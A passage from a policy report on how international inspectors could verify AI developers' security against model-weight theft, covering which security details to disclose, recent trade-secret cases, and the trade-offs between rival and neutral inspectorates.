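| All of these | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The location alone adds 0.08 to a thief's chance of success, and the staff list alone adds 0.04. Together they add 0.28, so an official who approved each disclosure separately would expect less than half of the actual increase in risk.

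The same figures show that when one fact is public, others can become more dangerous to disclose. If satellites have already revealed the site, disclosing its location adds nothing, but disclosing the staff list now raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.30, an increase of 0.20 instead of 0.04. When a fact is already public, there is good reason to stop protecting it and to reassess the facts a thief could combine with it.

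Analysts have always pieced together scraps like these, but the labour used to give the defender some protection, because somebody had to read the job adverts, match names to roles and notice that two dates coincided. AI agents can now search thousands of pages for such links much faster, and can repeat the search whenever a new document arrives. This makes the time spans in the first table less reliable. Daley's warning about future systems applies too, since notes from an old visit can become more useful even as the building they describe changes.

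Before a visit, the inspected side could use the same tools on itself by giving a capable model the public record and everything the inspectors would see, then asking what it can infer. This would catch some revealing combinations of facts that a tired official would miss, but not those that depend on the rival's secret sources. The result is therefore a minimum estimate of what the rival could learn.

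### What mattered in recent theft and recruitment cases

Two recent American criminal cases involved employees of AI companies, not inspectors. They still give some idea of which information is worth having.

Firmer evidence comes from a theft at Google. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

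In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, but sanctions are a government decision and do not restore the espionage verdict.

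Much of what Ding took concerned the kind of equipment that data-centre inspectors would walk past. The table above treats information as a means of stealing weights, but in this case the infrastructure's design was itself the target, so the list also needs an entry for know-how. The files seem to have kept their value, since Ding downloaded them to a personal computer in December 2023, when some had been in the cloud account for over a year. The case does not establish that anyone built anything with them. At the trial, the defence argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

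The theft was also not very skilful. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It worked for about a year because Ding already had access. Around June 2022, near the start of the copying, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. A recruiter making such an offer mainly needs to know who works on a valuable system and might like a bigger job.

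The second case has not reached trial, and most of the details are allegations. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder in the executive conference room, which he was not authorized to enter. It also alleges that he had used a productivity tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of senior staff (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

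If the complaint is right, the former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room was looking for information about layout and routine, which inspectors would pick up during an ordinary visit. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave until his stock had vested, meaning that the shares were his to keep. A recruiter who knows an engineer's vesting date can tell when the engineer will have less reason to stay.

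The link to a foreign state remains unproven. Alfozan faces no espionage charge, and by mid-October prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. In November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* (2026). His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing a CNBC report.

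Both cases suggest that facts about people deserve as much protection as facts about machines. But prosecutors can more easily charge an employee than a foreign intelligence service that broke in from abroad, and a company may never discover the most skilful thefts. An exposure list based only on court records would probably understate the importance of network layout and alarm coverage.

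## Deciding which security details can safely be disclosed

Once the inspected side has an exposure list, it has to decide which entries it can safely reveal. Advice about this has long conflicted. Many computer scientists hold that there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers in the Second World War were told that "loose lips sink ships".

### The case for openness

The computer scientists' advice goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that an army should be able to lose its cipher system to the enemy without harm, so long as it keeps the key secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the system means re-equipping and retraining everyone who uses it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

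Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how this idea spread from ciphers to computer security in general. They accept that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, since the attacker must first work out how it operates. But they object to relying on secrecy, because a company that does so may feel safer than it is, and outsiders lose the chance to spot its mistakes. They add that the principle does not require anyone to publish every detail.

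Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if its design is known, gives the inspecting side a good argument for seeing a developer's basic design. A developer at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, claims it can stop intelligence services that may already have learned the design by spying. If explaining the design to an inspector would make theft possible, that claim was already false.

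### When secrecy helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to work out when each side is right. He announced the resulting article in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), writing that both slogans are often wrong. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, his model sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

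| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly worthwhile in the open-source case and clearly harmful in the military one. In the information-sharing case it is both very helpful and very damaging, so the defender has to choose the recipients carefully. In the public-domain case it makes little difference.

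According to Swire, computers so often differ from military bases because of how many times an attacker can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well on the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it, or watches a companion fall in, will walk around it next time. Secrecy therefore loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Attackers can do all of this with publicly sold software, because they can buy a copy and experiment at home.

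The draft makes two exceptions that matter for inspections. First, an attack doesn't reveal a hidden camera as it does a pit, so an intruder can pass the camera many times and learn nothing. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) highlights the same point in the later article, which uses a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Second, a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, which makes the attackers' knowledge out of date.

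### Applying both arguments to a developer's network

Attackers anywhere in the world can probe a developer's outermost defences easily and as often as they like. Those defences do not stay secret for long, and the developer should assume that a capable rival already understands them. To attack the inner defences, an intruder must first get through the outer ones, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm. Because an intruder may get only a few tries, keeping details of the inner defences secret still has some value.

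Swire defended this distinction when the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on somebody else's system, to which the attacker has no continuous access (exchange preserved in Aitel 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). A developer's network is such a system, because there is only one of it and the developer controls who can reach it.

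Developers build their networks largely from products that others can also buy. A rival that knows which products a developer uses and how they are configured can study the same combination in its own laboratory. The rival may get few chances to attack the real network, but knowing the configuration can let it practise many times first. Disclosing only the general design reveals less, because it leaves the rival unsure what to practise on.

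Like hidden cameras, network alarms and monitoring keep their value as long as nobody describes them, because an attacker who fails may never find out which alarm caused the failure. Whether attackers share what they learn, which worried Swire in the case of hackers, matters less here because a state intelligence service keeps records and can return for years without anyone else's help.

Disclosure to a foreign inspector also does little to help the defence directly. Swire found that openness helps most when many separate users need to hear about a problem and nobody can order them to fix it, but a developer owns its network and can order the repairs itself. Swire also warns that organisations facing no market test tend to keep too much secret, and few customers can judge how well a developer guards its weights. The prospect of a visit might push a negligent developer to make repairs, but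 domestic testers might have the same effect.

So Kerckhoffs's principle is the better guide to the design of the defences, and Swire's military case fits the alarms. Deciding whether to disclose configurations and known faults is harder, but there is some experience to draw on.

### When foreign reviewers read the code

In 2016 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American technology company, let a Russian contractor called Echelon examine the source code of ArcSight, a program that warns analysts of possible attacks on a network. HPE wanted a certificate that would let it sell ArcSight to Russian public bodies. The US military used ArcSight to guard networks, including one that carried classified information. Echelon worked for FSTEC, a Russian defence agency, and was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB security service, according to a Reuters investigation published in Fortune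 as *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017).

HPE required Echelon's staff to work at an HPE site outside Russia, under close supervision, and to take no code away. Echelon's president said he had to report any weakness to the Russian government, but that he did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC confirmed that its laboratories tell foreign developers first. HPE said the review found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and gave no further details.

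Six former American intelligence officials, along with former ArcSight employees and independent experts, told Reuters that the review could help Russia find weaknesses and blind the military to an attack. Nobody Reuters spoke to knew of any hack that had resulted. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, pointed out that attackers would still have had to get past other defences. Reuters established that the review took place and that HPE had not told the Pentagon agency responsible for the networks, but not that the review caused any harm. However, a competent intelligence service would have tried to hide any use of what it learned.

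Companies disagreed about whether such conditions were enough. Cisco and SAP accepted Russian reviews. The security company Symantec had refused all government-mandated code reviews since early 2016 because it feared for the safety of its products, and its competitor McAfee made a similar decision in 2017 (Fortune, 2017).

In 2018, Congress chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban. The Pentagon cannot buy certain technology unless the supplier declares which foreign governments have reviewed its code. Senator Jeanne Shaheen called the measure the first of its kind, according to The Washington Times (2018). The Pentagon did not propose a rule to implement it until November 2024. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), covers reviews since August 2013 and would let the Secretary of Defense impose conditions on a purchase where a review has created a risk. It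 exempts open-source software, which fits Swire's model because foreign governments can already read public code.

Reading source code can reveal more now than it could in 2016, because AI systems can help find faults in it. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, November 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used an AI system to look for faults in the core of the Linux operating system. The work led to 59 bug reports and 38 accepted repairs, and the team demonstrated eight ways for someone with limited access to a machine to take full control of it. More than thirty years of public access to the code had not exposed all its faults. HPE's supervised room would protect less today if visitors could bring such a system.

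Britain went further than HPE by having people it trusted examine foreign equipment continuously. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Oxfordshire in 2010 to study the Chinese company's telecoms equipment, including its source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by a senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, oversaw the work.

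In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 it reported significant problems in how the company wrote software. In one product, reviewers had counted 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library, which made it hard to keep known faults out. The British authorities did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board published the kinds of fault it had found without explaining how to exploit them, while the centre reported individual weaknesses to Huawei.

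Britain's inspection of Huawei is the best evidence that a state can learn something important from inspecting a foreign company's security, and can tell the public about it without publishing instructions for an attack. There is no public evidence that Britain used the findings to attack Huawei's customers. But the arrangement depended on conditions that an AI agreement would lack. Huawei was trying to sell equipment to Britain, which could refuse to buy it. Network operators in many countries also used the equipment, so publishing its faults could help many defenders. Outsiders don't need to know about the faults in an AI developer's network to repair their own networks.

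The inspections also did not lead to quick repairs. According to the 2019 report, there had been no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. In 2020 the government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because American sanctions had cut the company off from its usual chips.

### When outsiders learn of a weakness before the repair

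Microsoft has long given security companies early details of vulnerabilities in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, so that the companies can prepare protections before attackers exploit them. This is what Swire calls the information-sharing case, because the recipients can defend many customers but any recipient could also leak the details.

Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Microsoft had expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its programme for sharing details of software flaws before they are made public, because the company had breached its non-disclosure agreement. According to Cyber Security News, the company had leaked sample attack code for a flaw in Windows. At least a dozen Chinese companies were members of the programme in 2025. Members normally received details 24 hours before the public, and a few trusted members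 received them up to five days before.

In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that Microsoft had warned its partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint as early as 7 July, a day before the first patch. The hackers then got around that patch, and Microsoft had to issue another. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, thought a partner had probably misused the warnings.

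The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a leak. A researcher outside the programme had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and others could have found a way in independently. Microsoft investigated whether a leak was to blame, but no public finding has confirmed it.

According to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), Microsoft nevertheless limited early access to vulnerability information for members in countries that require them to report weaknesses to the government, which would include China. The title of FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, overstates the change. Chinese members would still receive a general written description, but only when the fix came out, and they would not receive sample attack code, according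 to Windows Central. An inspection agreement could use the same compromise for weaknesses found during a visit.

The requirement to report comes from regulations that took effect in China in September 2021. A company that supplies network products in China must tell the industry ministry about a weakness in them within two days of learning of it. The rules also forbid anyone to pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. They encourage independent researchers to report to the state but do not hold them to the two-day deadline, so it is unclear whether the rules would have obliged a Microsoft partner to report a fault in SharePoint.

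The Chinese authorities have shown that they expect early reports. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because an Alibaba engineer had reported a serious fault in Log4j, a widely used software library, to its maintainers, but the company had not promptly told the ministry. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown weaknesses. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a report made under the rules.

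The law in an inspector's home country can matter more than the inspector's good faith. A Chinese contractor might sincerely promise confidentiality and still come under legal pressure to report what it finds. The United States has a similar problem, since its government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose weaknesses it discovers or keep them for its own use. Each side should therefore ask what the other's inspectors would have to report, to whom and how soon. Echelon's practice of telling the developer first would be a reasonable minimum, provided the developer also has time to fix the weakness.

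Developers have less and less time to repair a weakness before attackers can exploit it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full public disclosure of weaknesses with limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and raised the risk of a first attack. By November 2026, according to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, attackers could turn a weakness into a working attack within hours, while 38% of critical exposures covered by Microsoft's monthly updates remained open for more than five days. Microsoft sells protection for this interval, so it has an interest in the figures. Even so, a developer can no longer assume that it will have time to install a repair before an inspector's report becomes useful to attackers.

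### Sorting the details

A negotiator can sort most entries on the exposure list by asking whether the defence would still hold if a thief knew the detail. If it would, the developer can publish the detail. If the detail would help a thief, the developer can show it under agreed restrictions, provided that the inspecting side needs it to believe the claim and the developer can limit the damage by showing only part of it or by changing it afterwards without invalidating the finding. The developer should withhold everything else.

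| Detail | Treatment | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Publish | Capable attackers can already read them |
| Design principles, such as two-person approval for copying weights | Publish | A sound defence survives a thief who knows them |
| Encryption methods | Publish | Outside experts can test them, and only the keys need protection |
| Configuration of one barrier | Show under conditions | The developer has first repaired known faults, and inspectors do not see how the other barriers are set up |
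| Audit scope, dates and repaired faults | Show under conditions | The developer has confirmed the repairs and removed open findings |
| Keys and passwords | Never show | Whoever has them may be able to get in |
| Unfixed weaknesses | Never show while open | A foreign inspector cannot repair them |
| Detection gaps and alarm thresholds | Never show | These defences depend on surprise |

Once the developer has repaired a weakness everywhere it occurs, the record of it can be treated as an ordinary audit result. A configuration that reveals gaps in alarm coverage belongs with the detection gaps, whatever the document is called. The people compiling the disclosures also need to check each new one against what inspectors have already seen, in case the two together reveal more than either does alone. Facts about staff need separate treatment because the developer cannot change them after a visit.

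A developer that sorts the details alone will be tempted to label anything embarrassing an unfixed weakness. The two governments can reduce this temptation by agreeing on the categories before a visit and requiring the developer to name the category each time it refuses. A developer that withholds a weakness because it is unfixed should also have to give a date by which it will fix it. Obscurity does make an attacker work harder, as CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues, but it becomes a problem when owners try to hide a known flaw indefinitely.

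### Whether inspectors would only be certifying paperwork

Critics can fairly object that the withheld details are the ones that determine whether a thief would succeed. An inspector who isn't allowed to ask about unfixed weaknesses can't tell a developer with two minor ones from a developer with fifty serious ones, because both could present the same standards, the same orderly design and records of repaired faults.

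The Huawei centre had a version of this problem despite having far more access. Its reviewers could read the source code, but for years they could not confirm that it matched the software running in British networks, so they risked assessing the wrong code. Inspectors should therefore spend much of their effort connecting documents to the working system. Two checks would help without requiring them to see an open weakness. They could choose a repaired fault at random and watch an employee show that the repair is in place, or ask for a demonstration that no single person can approve a copy of the weights.

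The invented numbers from Coe and Vaynman's model can illustrate how many checks a deal might allow. With a moderate trade-off, a deal needed a chance of detection between 0.63 and 0.81, and outside monitoring provided 0.3. Suppose each permitted check has a 0.25 chance of catching a lapse that everything else has missed. Two checks raise the total to 0.61, just below the range. Three raise it to 0.70 and four to 0.78, which are both within the range, but a fifth would reveal too much.

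This works only if the checks are independent. If they all rely on documents the developer wrote, one set of false documents defeats them all. Three checks are then no better than one, with only about a 0.48 chance of detection, and the critics are right about that kind of inspection.

Inspectors can also review the withheld weaknesses on a later visit, when the developer can show which ones were open during the last visit, when it discovered each one and how long the repair took. A developer hiding a backlog of neglected weaknesses would then have to falsify both its history and its current state, and keep the two consistent. Because of the delay, however, inspectors might learn only in June that a serious weakness had been open since January, and someone could have copied the model weights in the meantime.

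Full access would not have given certainty either, since Zhang's team found faults in code that had long been public. If a developer claims to stop criminals and insiders, the permitted checks could probably support a useful verdict, provided inspectors confirmed that what they checked matches the live system. At SL5, a single open weakness may be enough for the attackers that level is meant to stop, so inspectors would still have to take part of the claim on the developer's word. The inspectors' certificate should list what they did not examine, so that neither government mistakes it for proof that the weights are safe.

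## Choosing between a rival's inspectors and a neutral inspectorate

Two governments that have agreed on what inspectors may see still have to agree on who the inspectors will be. Each could admit the other's officials. They could instead use the staff of an international inspectorate, or assemble an ad hoc team of nationals from third states that both accept. They could also form a mixed team from these groups.

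| Inspectors | Does the rival believe the result? | Who learns the secrets? | Technical skill | Who answers for a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's own officials | Yes, more than any other | The rival's government | High, since its security services can supply staff | Nobody, because reporting home is their job |
| International inspectorate | If it trusts the body's honesty and competence | The inspectorate, and any state with a source inside it | Hard to recruit and keep | The employee, if the director and home state act |
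| Nationals of third states | If it trusts their governments | Those governments, and perhaps their allies | Uneven | The individual, if the home state prosecutes |
| Mixed team | Probably, if its own member saw the evidence | Every government with a member | High | Hard to say, since several people knew |

The worked example from Coe and Vaynman's model gives a rough idea of how neutral an inspector has to be. A deal was possible only if the slope was below about 1.42, and inspection by the rival had a slope of 3. Suppose neutral inspectors learn everything the rival's officials would have learned, but only part of it reaches the rival. The slope falls in proportion, so a deal becomes possible if less than about 47% of the information reaches the rival (1.42 divided by 3). If the neutral inspectors are also less skilled, and add only half as much to the chance of detection from the same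 access, the host gives up twice as much for each gain in detection, and the limit falls to about 24%.

### What past treaties chose

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms-control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Bilateral treaties used institutional inspectors, the staff of an international body, in 4.9% of their mechanisms, while multilateral treaties did so in 47.4%.

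*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), which came out of the same research event, gives the raw counts. Of 61 bilateral mechanisms, 58 relied on the parties' own officials and three on an institution. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, about 20 relied on the parties' officials, ten on a body that the treaty created, and eight on an existing outside body. *Who Watches?* and *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) both count 31 agreements instead of 33, but the difference does not affect these shares.

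Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a practical explanation for these figures. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds cannot easily coordinate it. Two states need only two arrangements, one in each direction, while the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056 to all inspect each other. The figures therefore may not mean that rivals distrust neutral inspectors. The database also records what treaties provided for, not how well the inspections worked. One treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so the 61 bilateral entries represent far fewer separate decisions.

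Chennery and colleagues found that when parties inspected each other, they concentrated on particular items, while institutional inspectors received broader access to whole areas. For thirteen years, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it. They did not need to know how well the factory protected its secrets. An inspector judging an AI developer's defences needs broader access, so the long record of rivals counting each other's missiles supports using a rival's inspectors less than it seems to.

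Institutional bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when relations are hostile. It may also be because challenge provisions are concentrated in multilateral treaties, which use institutions more often anyway.

On the other hand, all ten clauses in the data that protect national technical means are in bilateral treaties. Washington and Moscow could check their inspectors' reports against satellite images. A government checking an AI developer's security would have much less to check inspectors' reports against, so it would have more reason to want its own people present at the inspection.

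Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and prepare an international inspectorate for later. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough and propose a new body modelled on the OPCW. Both teams are writing about AI treaties in general, in which inspectors might count chips or check how a company uses them, and neither discusses who should inspect a company's security.

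### The right to refuse an inspector

The OPCW's Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules on inspectors' nationality. The OPCW sends each member state the names, nationalities, ranks and professional backgrounds of its proposed inspectors. The state has 30 days to refuse any of them, without giving a reason. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and that objection takes effect after 30 days.

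However, once a state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the inspection team. Otherwise a state with something to hide could remove the best expert on the day the team arrives. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the director-general takes the problem to the OPCW's executive council.

A host can use this right to keep out people it knows to be intelligence officers, but also those most likely to find a fault. Experts who can judge the defences of a frontier AI developer are harder to replace than chemists, so an AI agreement might need to cap refusals, perhaps at a quarter of the list.

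The convention is stricter about challenge inspections, barring nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state from the team. But the requesting state may send an observer, who can be one of its own officials. The observer can enter wherever the inspected state allows, make recommendations, hear about the team's findings throughout the visit and contact the requesting state's embassy at any time. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the final report then records the refusal. The ban therefore limits the requesting state's influence over the verdict more than it limits what that state learns. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the ban went untested in practice during that period.

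Some American senators wanted to go further and exclude whole nationalities. In April 1997 the Senate debated a condition requiring the United States to reject every inspector from countries that had supported terrorism or violated American non-proliferation law. One supporter of the treaty called this a "meat ax approach" and warned that other countries would bar all American inspectors in return (Congressional Record, 1997). The condition also would not have kept out known spies from other countries. Another speech in the Congressional Record argued that the United States should refuse inspectors from "terrorist states like Iran" as a matter of policy. The Senate removed the condition before approving the treaty.

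The U.S. Code now lets the president decide, case by case, whether to object to a chemical weapons inspector. The president must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the inspector has belonged to a terrorist group, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being". No court can review the objection. An FBI agent also accompanies each inspection team, except at plants where the United States destroys its own chemical weapons. A host government would probably want similar powers over inspections of an AI developer, but a test as loose as "economic well-being" would let it refuse almost anyone who understood the technology.

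### What immunity prevents the host from doing

Inspectors need protection from the host, which could otherwise arrest a team that was about to report a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they have much the same immunities as diplomats. The host cannot detain them, search their living quarters or offices, or read their papers and records. It cannot prosecute them during the visit, and their immunity for official acts continues after they leave. They may send coded messages to headquarters.

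If an AI agreement copied these rules, an inspector could sketch a developer's network in a notebook and take it out of the country without letting the host read it. The host would be entitled to a copy of the data the inspectorate had gathered about its site, but could not check whether the copy was complete. It would have to negotiate an express exception to examine or keep inspectors' notes.

A host that suspects abuse can consult the OPCW's director-general, who alone can lift an inspector's immunity. The director-general must also investigate when a state alleges a breach of confidentiality, and must discipline any staff responsible. Employees' secrecy agreements last until five years after they leave, and the convention separately forbids them to disclose confidential information, with no time limit. But the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks. Under the same rules, a developer whose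 secrets leaked might see the employee responsible dismissed but receive no compensation from the organisation.

The United States has tried to fill this gap with its own law. If an inspector's actions make the government liable for damages, the U.S. Code authorises the attorney general to seek repayment in international tribunals and in the courts of the inspector's home country. It also lets American companies sue for damages in American courts. These remedies might deter an inspector who sells secrets for personal gain, but they would do little about one whose government ordered the leak, since that government is unlikely to help the victim.

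When rivals inspect each other, the main deterrent to misuse is that each side holds some of the other's secrets. A state that exploits what its inspectors learned can expect its rival to do the same or to expel those inspectors. This deterrent works best when the two sides have about as much to lose and can detect misuse, though a careful thief would try to hide where the information came from.

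### A draft agreement that shares everything with both rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies dangers from advanced AI. To stop states from building AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, the treaty would limit the computing power used in training and have inspectors monitor AI chips. It covers in unusual detail what a technical body should tell two rivals, although it is not a plan for checking security against theft.

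The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would collect declarations, coordinate monitoring and maintain lists of approved inspectors. Under Article X, this body "does not filter or withhold information" from either country. Both get everything it receives or produces, including monitoring data and inspection results.

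Other parts of the draft are more protective. The requesting and inspected states must both approve the members of a challenge team, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. The technical body must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. At sensitive sites, it can rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. These rules can keep a secret out of the body's files, but the duty to share applies to any secret that gets in.

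Taken literally, the sharing rule would require the technical body to pass an American developer's model weights to Beijing, since a state must give the body copies of certain trained models on request. Those models would be fairly small by current standards because the draft bans larger training runs, but an agreement meant to prevent theft could not include such a rule. The body also receives whistleblower reports and must protect the whistleblowers' identities, yet the sharing rule makes no exception for a report that accuses one of the two governments receiving it. Negotiators would have to specify which provision takes priority.

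Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the rule. They believe both powers will insist on verification "founded on their own analysis", and a government that suspects the technical body of hiding evidence will not rely on its conclusions. The draft also limits the role of neutral staff, even though it creates a technical body. A medium-sized training run cannot begin until inspectors representing the United States and China are both present and have approved it in writing. The two countries would also interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

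Under this rule, neutrality would still protect what inspectors notice but don't record, as long as they keep it to themselves. Neutral inspectors are less likely than a rival's officials to have orders to look for a recruit, and may notice less that would help a thief. They could also make the findings more credible to other countries, and the sharing rule does not entitle those countries to each other's secrets. But neutrality would not keep recorded details of an American developer's defences from China, or of a Chinese developer's defences from the United States, so the inspected side would have to treat everything in the body's files as disclosed to its rival.

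A security agreement could keep equal sharing but limit what inspectors record. If they record only their choices from agreed answers to questions such as whether two people must approve any copying of the weights, the technical body can give both governments its complete file without describing the defences to either. Each government then has less material to analyse for itself, so it has to trust the inspectors' answers more.

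### Whether inspectors can be neutral and competent

Inspectors have careers before and after their time at an inspectorate. The OPCW limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives away expertise. Inspectors nearing the limit must think about their next job, which may well be with a government or company at home. Longer contracts would help, as would a paid waiting period before former inspectors could join a security service or AI developer. Neither would stop an employee who had been reporting to an intelligence service all along, and states do use inspectorates for spying, as they did with the UN commission in Iraq.

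Governments may expect to gain some intelligence even from inspections that follow the rules. In the 1997 Senate debate on the chemical weapons treaty, a supporter of the treaty quoted Admiral Zumwalt, a member of the president's intelligence advisory board, who welcomed inspections because the results could be compared with what American agencies already knew. Any well-informed reader of a neutral inspectorate's report can make the same kind of comparison.

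Recruitment may be harder still. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. This comparison probably overstates the gap an inspectorate would face, since it would need security specialists more than people who train models. Pay is also the easier part of recruitment to fix. The OPCW has about a hundred inspectors, and paying that many people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is little compared with what the leading developers spend.

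Paying inspectors more would not create experts in uninvolved countries. A ban on both sides' nationals, like the one for chemical challenge inspections, would exclude many of the people with experience defending frontier models, who are American or Chinese. China might see a British specialist as an American ally, and experts from elsewhere may have worked for American companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that developers may need help from their own state's intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5, and a neutral body could not easily get the same help. A neutral inspectorate therefore looks most practical for claims up to SL3, which private security companies can also assess.

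A central body would also hold information about both sides' developers, making it a valuable target for thieves. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that companies might send a central authority confidential lists of all the equipment in their data centres. Confidentiality could make companies more willing to take part, but an intruder could use the lists to learn what several of them had installed, and inspectorates have leaked before. The safest response is to limit what a leak or theft could reveal, by keeping detailed records locked at each site and using separate staff for each country.

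Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would certify national systems of regulation. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips. If the agency mostly examined national regulators' work, it would need to see less of each developer's defences, which would be another way to limit what an inspectorate knows. But the rival would then have to trust a regulator that answers to the other government.

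Mixed arrangements can work between former rivals. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint nuclear agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, while the IAEA inspects both countries. Each government can check the other's plants directly, and outsiders have a separate check through the IAEA. But the two countries had already decided to end their nuclear competition, and their inspectors account for nuclear material rather than look for weaknesses in the plants' security.

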